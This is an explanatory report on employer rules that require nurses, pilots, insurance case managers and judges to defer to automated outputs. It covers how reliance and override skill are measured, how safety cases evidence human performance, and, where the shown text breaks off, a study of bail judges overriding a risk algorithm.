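# Requiring skilled staff to defer to automated systems, and how safety cases evidence human reliance

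## Deference, override and safety cases: the basic ideas

In hospitals, courts, nuclear plants and many other workplaces, trained staff work with automated systems that predict, diagnose or raise alarms. Staff will sometimes disagree with an output, so the employer needs a policy on which answer stands. Some employers adopt a deference rule, which requires staff to follow the output, either always or unless stated conditions hold. Safety regulators approach the same problem by seeking evidence that people will use a plant's alarms or a medical device's readings correctly. In this report, the operator is the person who uses the output at work, such as a nurse, radiologist, judge or control-room operator. The operating organisation is the body that runs the system and employs that person.

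Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, faced such a rule when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol specified a treatment for flagged patients, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) gives much the same account, but reports that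 the physician ordered a slow infusion of fluids rather than dopamine. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case and described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

Hart may well have agreed that the woman had sepsis. He objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the flag, so he was supposed to defer to both a prediction and an instruction the hospital had added to it. Nobody gave her the full dose, so its effect on her is unknown.

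By contrast, Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong because it took no account of her patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes how she understood that overriding the alert required a physician's approval and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The medical center told the Journal that such protocols are recommended but not required. National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 percent reported that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent needed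 permission from a physician or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, and its figures reflect nurses' understanding of the rules, which an employer may dispute, as Beebe's did.

An employer can also leave staff formally free to override a system but make doing so burdensome and risky. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probably malignant. To override the flag, the endocrinologist must write a justification for skipping the biopsy and accept liability if the tool was right.

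### Who was right, and whose answer stood

Reliance is how an operator acts on a system's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, and point out that a person can rely on advice without trusting it. Beebe did this. An override is a decision that departs from the system's output.

When a question has two possible answers (septic or not) and the operator and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right, which leaves four outcomes.

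| Who was right | Whose answer stood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| System | System | Correct reliance |
| System | Operator | Under-reliance (a wrong override) |
| Operator | Operator | Correct override |
| Operator | System | Over-reliance |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses different names for the same outcomes. In the order of the rows, they are correct adherence, detrimental overriding, corrective overriding and detrimental adherence. When there are more than two possible answers, the operator and the system can disagree and both be wrong.

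Over-reliance is an outcome that can have several causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or the lack of one, in place of one's own checking. A nurse shows this bias by skipping an examination because no alert has sounded, or by treating every alert as a diagnosis. Jeff Breslin, a trauma nurse in Michigan who trains other nurses, told the Journal that newer colleagues often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Beebe's case is in the same row of the table, but she had formed her own judgment and gave way because of the rule. More training in scepticism would therefore not help her, while loosening the rule would do little for Breslin's trainees.

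Override skill is the share of an operator's overrides that are correct. Researchers more often report relative self-reliance, which is how often people keep their own answer when they began with the right one and the advice was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) pairs it with relative AI-reliance, which covers the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance can differ sharply from override skill. Suppose an operator overrides only when the error is glaring. In 50 cases her first answer is right and the system's is wrong, but she overrides the system in only 10 of them. She never overrides a correct output. Her override skill is 100 percent and her relative self-reliance is 20 percent. An employer needs to know her override skill to decide whether to let her overrides stand, but her relative self-reliance matters more if the employer hopes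 she will catch the system's errors.

"Right" here means right in hindsight, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to grading people that way. Two loan applicants may look identical and receive the same prediction, yet one repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. The paper proposes that reliance is appropriate when a person accepts advice from a system they could expect to perform better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. Counting over many overrides reduces the effect of luck. But under the paper's proposal, the right policy depends on how accurate the particular person is, which the operating organisation may never have measured.

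### Why overall accuracy hides reliance

Suppose a nurse and a system assess the same 1,000 patients. They agree on 800 and are right about 780 of those. In the 200 disagreements, the system is right 120 times and the nurse 80 times. Alone, the system would be right about 90 percent of the patients and the nurse about 86 percent.

A nurse who follows the system in every disagreement and a nurse who overrides it 80 times, correctly in 40 of them, both finish with 900 correct decisions, because each correct override adds one right decision and each wrong override removes one. Their shared 90 percent accuracy hides a difference in their errors. The first nurse accepted 80 wrong outputs and rejected no right ones, while the second accepted 40 wrong outputs and rejected 40 right ones. If a missed infection does more harm than an unnecessary blood test, that difference could matter a great deal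 to patients.

Accuracy can also rise without anyone getting better at telling good outputs from bad. A third nurse, who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, would on average override the system 100 times, be right in 40 of those cases, and finish with 880 correct decisions. Instructing this nurse always to follow the system would raise that to 900. Schoeffer argues in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that following recommendations more often, even blindly, can raise expected accuracy without improving discernment. Mishra and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system. Explanations improved the participants' accuracy by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

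Two people who rely on an AI in the same way can also differ in accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the hypothetical example of Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and both do the work themselves when it is wrong. With the AI's help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent and Blake's from 50 to 55 percent.

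For these reasons, researchers who want to measure reliance look at disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the system merely confirms the person's first answer, since nothing in them shows which of the two the person relied on. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the restriction into a formula. If *a* is the final decision, *y*<sup>AI</sup> the system's recommendation and *y*<sup>H</sup> the person's own, then the reliance level is

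γ = Pr[ *a* = *y*<sup>AI</sup> | *y*<sup>AI</sup> ≠ *y*<sup>H</sup> ],

the probability that the person goes with the system, given that the two differ. Guo and colleagues then compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall in performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The nurse with 80 overrides shows why the split is useful. If the signs at the bedside were always enough to settle who was right, an ideal nurse would also override 80 times out of 200, and would finish with 980 correct decisions. The real nurse follows the system exactly as often as she should and still loses 80 decisions, all of them through choosing the wrong cases.

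Such measurements require the operator's own answer from before the output appeared. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a two-step procedure in which people answered, saw the advice and answered again. Ordinary work rarely leaves such a record. A hospital can count the alerts that nurses rejected, but its records don't distinguish a nurse who had doubts and went along from one who agreed. Override skill is easier to measure from ordinary records, provided that someone later learns who was right, which nobody could in Hart's case. An employer might make up for the missing first answer with a planned test. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests experiments that artificially change whether the system or the person has the better answer. The laboratory work is also limited as a guide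 for employers, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, whereas deference rules bind trained staff.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, the holder of a nuclear site licence must produce one for any operation that may affect safety, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it. A claim is a statement the author wants the reader to accept. Evidence is the material offered in support, such as test results, records or analysis. The argument is the reason the evidence, if sound, makes the claim believable. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, repeats the principle that a safety case should support its claims and arguments with appropriate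 evidence and validate its assumptions about performance by experiment or analysis.

Some claims are about people; ONR's guide calls them human-based safety claims. Here is an invented one, about a person who checks an automated alarm:

- Claim: when the high-temperature alarm sounds, the operator will check it against a separate gauge and, if the gauge confirms it, close the valve within ten minutes.
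- Argument: the check and the closure take about three minutes, the gauge is within sight of the desk, and every operator has practised the written procedure, so ten minutes is enough.
- Evidence: timings from simulator exercises, the procedure itself, and training records.

A reader can challenge this argument in two ways. The evidence may be poor, for instance if only two crews took part in the exercises, or it may be good but not support the claim. Suppose every alarm in the simulator was genuine. An operator who closed the valve each time without looking at the gauge would have passed with excellent timings. Because the exercise would have covered only cases in which following the system was correct, it could not have revealed over-reliance on a false alarm or a failure to notice high temperature when the alarm did not sound.

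Alarms that depend on machine learning make this gap more pressing. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an advisory report to the regulator, lists possible uses of the technology, including alerting an operator that safety systems may be under stress. It concludes that the existing safety principles are strong, but that the guidance beneath them will probably need interpretation before anyone can apply it meaningfully to systems that use machine learning.

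### Average, nearly every, or named

"The operator" in the alarm claim can mean three things. The claim may be that operators handle 95 alarms in 100 correctly on average across the workforce. It may be that nearly every operator is reliable, with at least 19 of the plant's 20 operators each handling 90 or more alarms in 100 correctly. Or it may be that a named operator, the woman on shift tonight, handles 90 or more in 100 correctly.

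A claim about average performance can be true even when the stronger claims are false. Suppose all 20 operators in one plant handle 95 of every 100 alarms successfully, while in another plant 18 of the 20 never fail and the other two fail half the time. Both plants average 95 percent, but the claim about nearly every operator holds only in the first. In the second, safety on a given night depends on who is on shift.

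The claims also need different evidence. A test that gives each of the 20 operators one alarm can estimate the average, but it would produce 19 successes, on average, in either plant, so the result would hardly distinguish the two. To support a claim about nearly every operator, the tester has to put many operators through enough repeated trials to distinguish a weak operator from an unlucky one. A claim about a named operator needs a record of that person's own performance. Flipping a coin would give at least seven correct overrides out of ten about 17% of the time, so a short record can make an unskilled operator look skilled. Employers often fall back on a recorded trait, such as years of experience or specialty. Such a trait can support a claim about the average member of a group, but how well it predicts one member's performance depends on how much people within the group differ.

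### Two questions

A hospital that requires every nurse to defer to a sepsis alert may believe only that nurses' overrides do more harm than good in total. It may instead believe that hardly any nurse overrides well enough to deserve an exemption, which is much harder to support because it is a claim about nearly every nurse rather than the average. Policies that ask staff to catch the system's errors also lack the evidence they need about how well staff override it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He wants agencies to produce evidence for that assumption before they adopt the algorithm. A requirement to defer should have to meet the same test, because it also depends on how good the overrides are.

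Nuclear licensees and medical device makers already have to show regulators that people will use equipment correctly, and they have developed methods for doing so. The second question is whether their evidence supports a claim about the average operator, nearly every operator, or the particular person on duty when an automated system's output is wrong.

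## What deference rules require and when they improve decisions

A deference rule determines what operators may do when they disagree with an output. A strict mandate makes them follow it, perhaps with an exception for immediate danger. A default lets them depart from it if they write down a reason or get someone's approval. A permitted band lets them change a numerical output by up to a set amount. A one-way rule allows overrides in only one direction. For example, a nurse could start treatment when no alert has sounded but could not cancel treatment when one has.

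### Pilots and collision warnings

Aviation has a strict deference rule for the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS, or TCAS in its most common version), which airliners carry to detect nearby aircraft from their transponder signals. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, the system issues a resolution advisory, usually a command to climb or descend. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even when it conflicts with an air traffic control instruction, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

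Pilots had less consistent guidance in July 2002, when a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 approached each other at night, at the same altitude, near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the BFU, the German agency that investigates air accidents, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began descending. Just as the controller finished speaking, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system commanded a climb and the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb. The instructor pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller then repeated his instruction. The Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their system's command and descended too, and the collision killed everyone on both aircraft.

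The Tupolev crew's manual contradicted itself. It listed the response to a climb advisory as a recommendation and described air traffic control as "the main and major condition of collision avoidance", but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The BFU rated both crews' qualifications and experience as high, but neither of the Tupolev's pilots had ever responded to a real advisory or practised one in a simulator. FlightGlobal reported that the investigators recommended that international rules require pilots to obey advisories whatever a controller says.

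The case for this mandate holds even if pilots have good judgment, because a pilot does not know what the other aircraft's system is commanding. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange data so that one commands a climb and the other a descent. The UK CAA's *Flight Operations Department Communication 19/2002* (2002), issued after the collision, gives that exchange as the reason never to manoeuvre against an advisory. A pilot's decision to descend might be safe if the other aircraft stays level and fatal if it also descends. Later guidance, the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, adds that a crew who ignore an advisory restrict the other system's options, leaving it less effective than if their own aircraft had carried no system.

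European regulators have also ruled out the pilot's own eyesight as a reason to override. EASA's *ACAS II* (2020), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, recommends that manuals give no credit to a crew's sighting of traffic if it contradicts an advisory, because the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered it. There is little time to check. The system's designers assume that pilots will react within five seconds. (Nuclear regulators deal with a similar shortage of time by limiting which urgent actions a plant may leave to its operators.)

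A critic writing in FlightGlobal called the BFU's proposal misguided, arguing that any mandatory manoeuvre must be known to work and that the collision-avoidance algorithms fail in some conflicts among several aircraft. The Tupolev's crew may have believed they were in such a conflict. The exception for danger gives a pilot some protection against a bad command, but only if the pilot recognises the danger in time. The mandate does not shift responsibility to the system. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* states that nothing in the rules relieves the pilot in command of the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision.

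### A one percent band

The best-known example of a permitted band comes from allegations against naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to project how long patients will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Patients and their estates are suing, and their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1 percent of the projected days and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. Ars Technica, relaying documents that the health news outlet STAT had obtained, reported that the target was 3 percent in 2022 and 1 percent in 2023. One case manager told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on her paperwork. The Association of Health Care Journalists reported that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when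 employees argued that a patient needed more time.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. In a statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, it maintained that coverage decisions are made only by medical directors, "not by AI". The courts have not decided who is right, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) directed the company to hand over records of pay, performance evaluations and discipline for the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay. Those records could show whether the band existed and what happened to staff who went outside it. The order also cites a Senate report's finding that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, though a higher denial rate does not by itself show that staff were following the program. The two sides were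 still arguing over the pleadings in August 2026, when the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) opposed a late attempt to add a defence.

If the allegation is true, the effect on staff would depend on whether the band applied to each patient or to a whole caseload. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a band on each patient would prevent a case manager from adding even one day. Across 100 such patients, 1 percent comes to 20 days, enough to give five people four extra days each. The Online News Association's *Denied by AI*, an award entry for STAT's reporting, describes an overall target, which suggests that the band applied to a whole caseload. But once case managers had used up their allowance, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. The allowance would also be the same whether or not a case manager's extensions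 usually proved necessary.

### Defaults and one-way overrides

Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist works under a default, because skipping a biopsy requires a written justification. Beebe, the oncology nurse, believed she worked under one too, although her hospital called its protocol a recommendation. Neither example comes from the text of an employer's rule, and such defaults are easier to find in commentary than in published policies.

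A default can be almost as strict as a mandate or hardly restrict anyone, depending on what an override requires. Typing a one-sentence justification takes a minute, but finding a physician to approve an override during a night shift may take so long that the nurse follows the system instead. Either requirement discourages operators who are unsure of themselves, including some who are usually right, but not those who are often wrong and always confident. A default therefore favors overrides by confident operators, which helps only if they are also the skilled ones.

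The collision-avoidance rule contains the closest documented example of a one-way override, which lets the operator do less than the system commands but never the opposite. A pilot who is told to climb but cannot do so safely may decline, but must not descend. In medicine, the usual reason for a one-way rule would be that one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

### Rules that protect the override

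Some rules require the opposite of deference. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to decide, in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse the output". This requirement does not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that an amending law has moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Among the policies Green surveyed, one from Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review".

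Operators who can override a system also need to know when to do so. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that guidelines which call for overruling a system "when necessary" leave that judgment entirely to the user, who may dislike algorithms and reject good advice. Their example is the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where a crash seriously injured five people in 2015 after a person overruled a computerised safety system. They also acknowledge that researchers have paid little attention to patients harmed because someone overruled a correct AI output.

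Green objects that if people cannot reliably catch a system's errors, giving them that task and the power to override the system lets the agency and the vendor blame them when something goes wrong. If an employer also imposed a deference rule, staff would formally keep the power to override but would face discipline for using it and blame for failing to use it.

### Should an expert defer to a more accurate system?

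Philosophers have considered the same disagreement from the clinician's side. As Pozzi and colleagues recount, Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. Deferring would seem "a reasonable choice" because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts' opinions, but the dermatologist will struggle to decide how much weight to give the output without knowing how the algorithm reached it. Bjerring and Busch (2021) go further, arguing that a practitioner who meets her obligations as a reasoner will adopt a superior system's verdict. They worry that this will make medicine less centred on the patient. Practical know-how may excuse her from following the system, but she has to show why.

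A system's better overall accuracy is not enough to justify deference, because it does not show that the system is right in the particular cases a clinician would override. A good clinician overrides the system where it is weak. In the earlier 1,000-patient example, the nurse was right for 86 percent of patients and the system for 90 percent, but an ideal nurse who always knew when to override the system would have been right for 98 percent.

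Pozzi and colleagues show how that could happen with an invented patient, a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to withhold treatment and monitor the patient closely. The system has compared the patient with many similar ones, while Dr. Parker has heard the patient describe bad experiences with blood thinners. Clinical guidelines leave room for either choice. Both could be partly right, and the system's output might lead Dr. Parker to choose a short course of treatment that neither had first proposed. The example illustrates that the more accurate party may lack relevant information, but it cannot show how often physicians like Dr. Parker make better decisions because of the extra information they have.

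In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) distinguishes two views of deference. On the first, which he calls AI Preemptionism, the output of a demonstrably superior system replaces the user's own reasons. The argument for this view is that when a system has a reliably better track record than its users, any weight they give to their own judgment risks moving the answer away from the better source. On the second view, which Lange defends, the output is a strong reason that users should combine with their own. The European guidance on collision warnings is close to the first view, because it tells pilots to ignore what they can see.

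Lange thinks that replacing one's own reasons is riskier with AI than with a human authority. A system may have missed something that the user knows, and its good record encourages users to assume that it has taken everything into account. It may also give no reasons, in which case a doctor who abandons her own has nothing to put in their place. He therefore recommends deferring to a qualified system unless one of four conditions holds:

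- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system;
- evidence shows that the system is biased or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Beebe could have relied on Lange's fourth condition, since she believed that the alert took no account of her patient's leukaemia. But operators have to judge for themselves whether the condition applies, and those with poor judgment may see new evidence in many cases. EASA's bulletin rejects a pilot's sighting of traffic as grounds for an override because the pilot may have seen the wrong aircraft. Whether the fourth condition improves decisions depends on how often the people who invoke it are right.

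Lange points out that specialists who always defer may lose the skill they need to notice when a system has gone wrong, so a mandate that is justified this year could be harder to abandon later. A comparison of today's error rates would miss this risk. He also concedes that few current systems would meet his standard for deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

### Asking for a second opinion

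Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement" under which a physician whose initial diagnosis conflicts with the AI system's must obtain a second opinion from another physician, so that neither the first physician nor the system decides alone. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the result, which Kempt and Nagel argue a doctor and an AI system cannot do on equal terms.

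Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a clot may not be able to wait. The second physician also has human limits and biases, and might propose a third treatment. The rule does nothing when the physician and the system agree on the wrong answer.

The benefit also depends on who gives the second opinion. In the 1,000-patient example, the nurse and the system disagreed about 200 patients, and the system was right about 120 of them. If a second clinician settled every disagreement, they would have to be right in more than 60 percent of the disputed cases to do better than a mandate. Someone who is right about 90 percent of all 1,000 patients would still do worse than a mandate if more than 80 of their 100 errors fell among the disputed cases, which are likely to be the difficult ones. A hospital that adopts the rule therefore has to know how skilled the second clinician is, rather than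 the first. It would at least collect useful data, since the rule requires physicians to commit to their own diagnosis, which ordinary records rarely contain.

### How liability changes what staff do

So far the operator has been trying only to get the answer right. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model what happens when an error made against a system's advice also carries a personal penalty, such as an audit or public blame. The decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as treating a patient or jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as sending the patient home. Let *c*<sub>I</sub> be the cost of a safe action that turns out to be unnecessary and *c*<sub>II</sub> the cost of a risky action that goes wrong. Someone who wants only to minimise these costs should take the risky action if the probability of a bad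 outcome is no higher than

*p*\* = *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>).

Now add a penalty Δ, which the decision-maker pays if the system recommended the safe action, he or she took the risky one, and it went wrong. The threshold drops to

*c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ).

Suppose an unnecessary sepsis treatment does 1 unit of harm and a missed infection does 9. Without a penalty, a nurse should withhold treatment when the chance of infection is 10 percent or less. A penalty of 10 units lowers her threshold to 5 percent. If she examines a flagged patient and puts the chance of infection at 7 percent, the penalty gives her a reason to treat even though withholding treatment is better for the patient. The hospital then gets no benefit from what she learned at the bedside. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest compensating by having the system give the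 penalised recommendation less often, or give no recommendation when it is least certain.

Liability can also lead staff to rely less on an automated system. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models physicians who either quickly confirm an AI system's diagnosis or make their own, and who bear a share of the loss from any error. In the paper's example, independent diagnosis is right 95 percent of the time and AI-assisted diagnosis 90 percent, an error causes a loss of 2,000 units, and independent diagnosis takes the physician 60 more units of effort. Independent diagnosis reduces the expected loss by 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 units, so physicians will choose it only if they bear more than 60 percent of the loss.

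These models differ in which errors physicians are penalised for. A physician penalised for every error has a reason to choose the more accurate method, which Xiao's model assumes is independent diagnosis. If physicians are penalised only for errors they make when overriding the system, they have a reason to defer even when it is probably wrong. Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist, who accepts liability if the tool was right, has this incentive to defer. Xiao's model also assumes that all physicians are equally accurate, so it cannot help an employer decide which of them should work independently.

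A penalty also makes an employer's records misleading. In the sepsis example, the nurse would cancel treatment only if she was at least 95 percent sure that there was no infection, rather than 90 percent. Staff therefore override less often, and their overrides are more likely to be correct. Even if nearly all of the recorded overrides were correct, the employer could not assume that staff would do as well without the penalty. A small number of overrides also would not show that staff usually agreed with the system.

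### When discretion beats a mandate

Suppose that a decision has two possible answers and that both kinds of error are equally costly. Operator *j* overrides the system in a share *r*<sub>j</sub> of all cases and is right in a share *q*<sub>j</sub> of those overrides, so *q*<sub>j</sub> is the operator's override skill. Compare this with a mandate, under which the system's answer always stands. The two policies differ only in the cases that the operator overrides, where each correct override adds one right decision and each wrong one removes one. The change in correct decisions per case is therefore

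*r*<sub>j</sub>*q*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>j</sub>) = *r*<sub>j</sub>(2*q*<sub>j</sub> − 1).

Discretion helps if *q*<sub>j</sub> is above one half and does harm if it is below. An operator who overrides 10 percent of cases and is right in 65 percent of those overrides adds 30 correct decisions per 1,000 cases. At 45 percent, the same number of overrides results in 10 fewer correct decisions.

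The system's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula, but it limits how often an operator's overrides can be correct. If a system is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, an operator who overrides it 100 times can be right at most 10 times, because there are only 10 errors to correct. As systems improve, operators have to override them less often to keep more than half of their overrides correct.

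With more than two possible answers, as in Dr. Parker's case, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, which changes nothing. The gain is then *r*<sub>j</sub>(*q*<sub>j</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>), where *s*<sub>j</sub> is the share of overrides in which the system was right. An operator who is right in only 40 percent of overrides still improves results if the system would have been right in 30 percent. The formula also assumes that one operator's override does not affect anyone else's results. That assumption fails for two aircraft on a collision course, so pilots could need a mandate even if they all had excellent judgment.

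### When one error is worse than the other

If the two errors have different costs, it matters which way the operator overrides. Take the sepsis costs again, with 1 unit for an unnecessary treatment and 9 for a missed infection. A nurse who cancels treatment after an alert saves 1 unit if she is right and loses 9 if she is wrong. Each such override is worth, on average,

*q* − 9(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 9,

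which is positive only if she is right more than 90 percent of the time. A nurse who starts treatment when there is no alert saves 9 units if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. That override is worth 9*q* − (1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 1, so she needs to be right only 10 percent of the time. More generally, if *a* is the harm an override prevents when it is right and *b* the harm it causes when it is wrong, then the operator's override skill must exceed *b* / (*a* + *b*).

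These thresholds justify a one-way rule. Suppose one nurse is right in 45 percent of her overrides and another in 65 percent, and that these rates hold in both directions. Both should be free to start treatment without an alert, but not to cancel it after one, so the hospital can write a single rule without knowing which nurse is better. A nurse's skill will probably differ between the two directions, though, and if infections are rare among patients without an alert, even the 10 percent threshold might be hard to reach. A hospital that measured only overall override skill would miss this.

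### One hundred operators

When the two errors are equally harmful, differences between operators become harder to ignore. In a hypothetical workplace, 100 operators each handle 1,000 cases and override the system in 10 percent of them. Eighty of the operators are right in 45 percent of their overrides, and the other 20 are right in 65 percent. Economists have estimated real proportions of this kind for bail judges. Each of the 80 makes 10 fewer correct decisions than under a mandate to defer, and each of the 20 makes 30 more.

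| Who may override | Change from the 80 | Change from the 20 | Total compared with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (mandate) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | −800 | +600 | −200 |
| Only the skilled 20 | 0 | +600 | +600 |
| Those who pass an imperfect screen | −160 | +480 | +320 |

The imperfect screen passes 80 percent of the 20 skilled operators and 20 percent of the other 80, or 16 people from each group. Half of those who pass are therefore poor overriders. Their combined overrides still gain 320 correct decisions, because the screen excludes 64 of the 80 operators who do harm and only four of the 20 who help. If the employer instead chose 32 people at random, their overrides would lose 64 correct decisions on average.

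An employer choosing between a mandate and full discretion does not need this information about individuals. Of the 10,000 overrides in this workplace, 4,900 are correct, which is less than half, so the mandate produces more correct decisions. The employer could work this out without knowing who made each override. It has to count overrides rather than people, though, because operators who override often affect the total more. If the 80 weaker operators overrode only 5 percent of their cases, they would lose 400 correct decisions instead of 800, and full discretion would produce 200 more correct decisions than the mandate, even though nobody's override skill had changed.

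It takes more to show that the mandate is the best rule available. The mandate gives up the 600 correct decisions that the skilled 20 would have added, and recovering them depends on the employer's ability to identify those 20 people. Even an imperfect screen for deciding who may override the system can improve on the mandate. Before counting the cost of running it, a screen that passes 80 percent of the skilled operators does better if it passes fewer than 60 percent of the others. A screen that passes both groups at the same rate always does worse than the mandate here, so seniority, for example, is useful only if it correlates with override skill.

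An employer might have other reasons for treating everyone alike. Green describes a long-standing conflict in courts and welfare offices between applying the same rule to every case and responding to individual circumstances. If only 20 of 100 operators have discretion, two people with identical files could get different decisions depending on who handled them. A court might accept 600 additional errors to avoid that, but a hospital probably should not. The employer would be defending the mandate for its consistency, and could also claim that it produces the most correct decisions only if it had looked for skilled overriders and found none. A strictly enforced mandate makes that search difficult, because staff who may never override leave no record of how well they would have done it.

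## How well judges, managers and physicians override algorithms

Researchers can measure override skill in bail courts because judges there often see an algorithm's recommendation and can reject it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) measured how well 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city overrode such recommendations between October 2016 and March 2020.

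A bail judge decides whether a defendant may go home until trial. The law in this city directs judges to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, defined as missed court dates and new arrests, and allows them no other aim. Judges receive a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. The algorithm recommended detaining about 16 percent of defendants. Judges released 54 percent of those defendants and detained 12 percent of those the algorithm would have released. Overall, they overrode 18 percent of recommendations in 37,855 cases.

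### The outcomes that detention hides

A court learns whether a judge was right to override an algorithm only when the judge releases the defendant. If the judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, that person cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence on the street, so the court cannot tell whether the judge was right.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would also release 80, but both would release only 70 of the same people. Twelve of the judge's 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 15 percent, and eight of those twelve are among the shared 70. The ten people whom only the algorithm would have released stay in jail. The algorithm's misconduct rate would be 10 percent if all ten would have behaved and 22.5 percent if none would have, so the judge's record alone is not enough to tell which did better. When Angelova and colleagues applied these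 two extreme assumptions to real cases, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

They narrowed that range using the way the court assigns cases. The court sits around the clock and judges rotate through shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. Judges on comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants, and differences in their results come from their decisions.

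The researchers first estimated how often defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone. No judge did that, but some released more than 95 percent of defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and fitted a line through the 62 points. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent.

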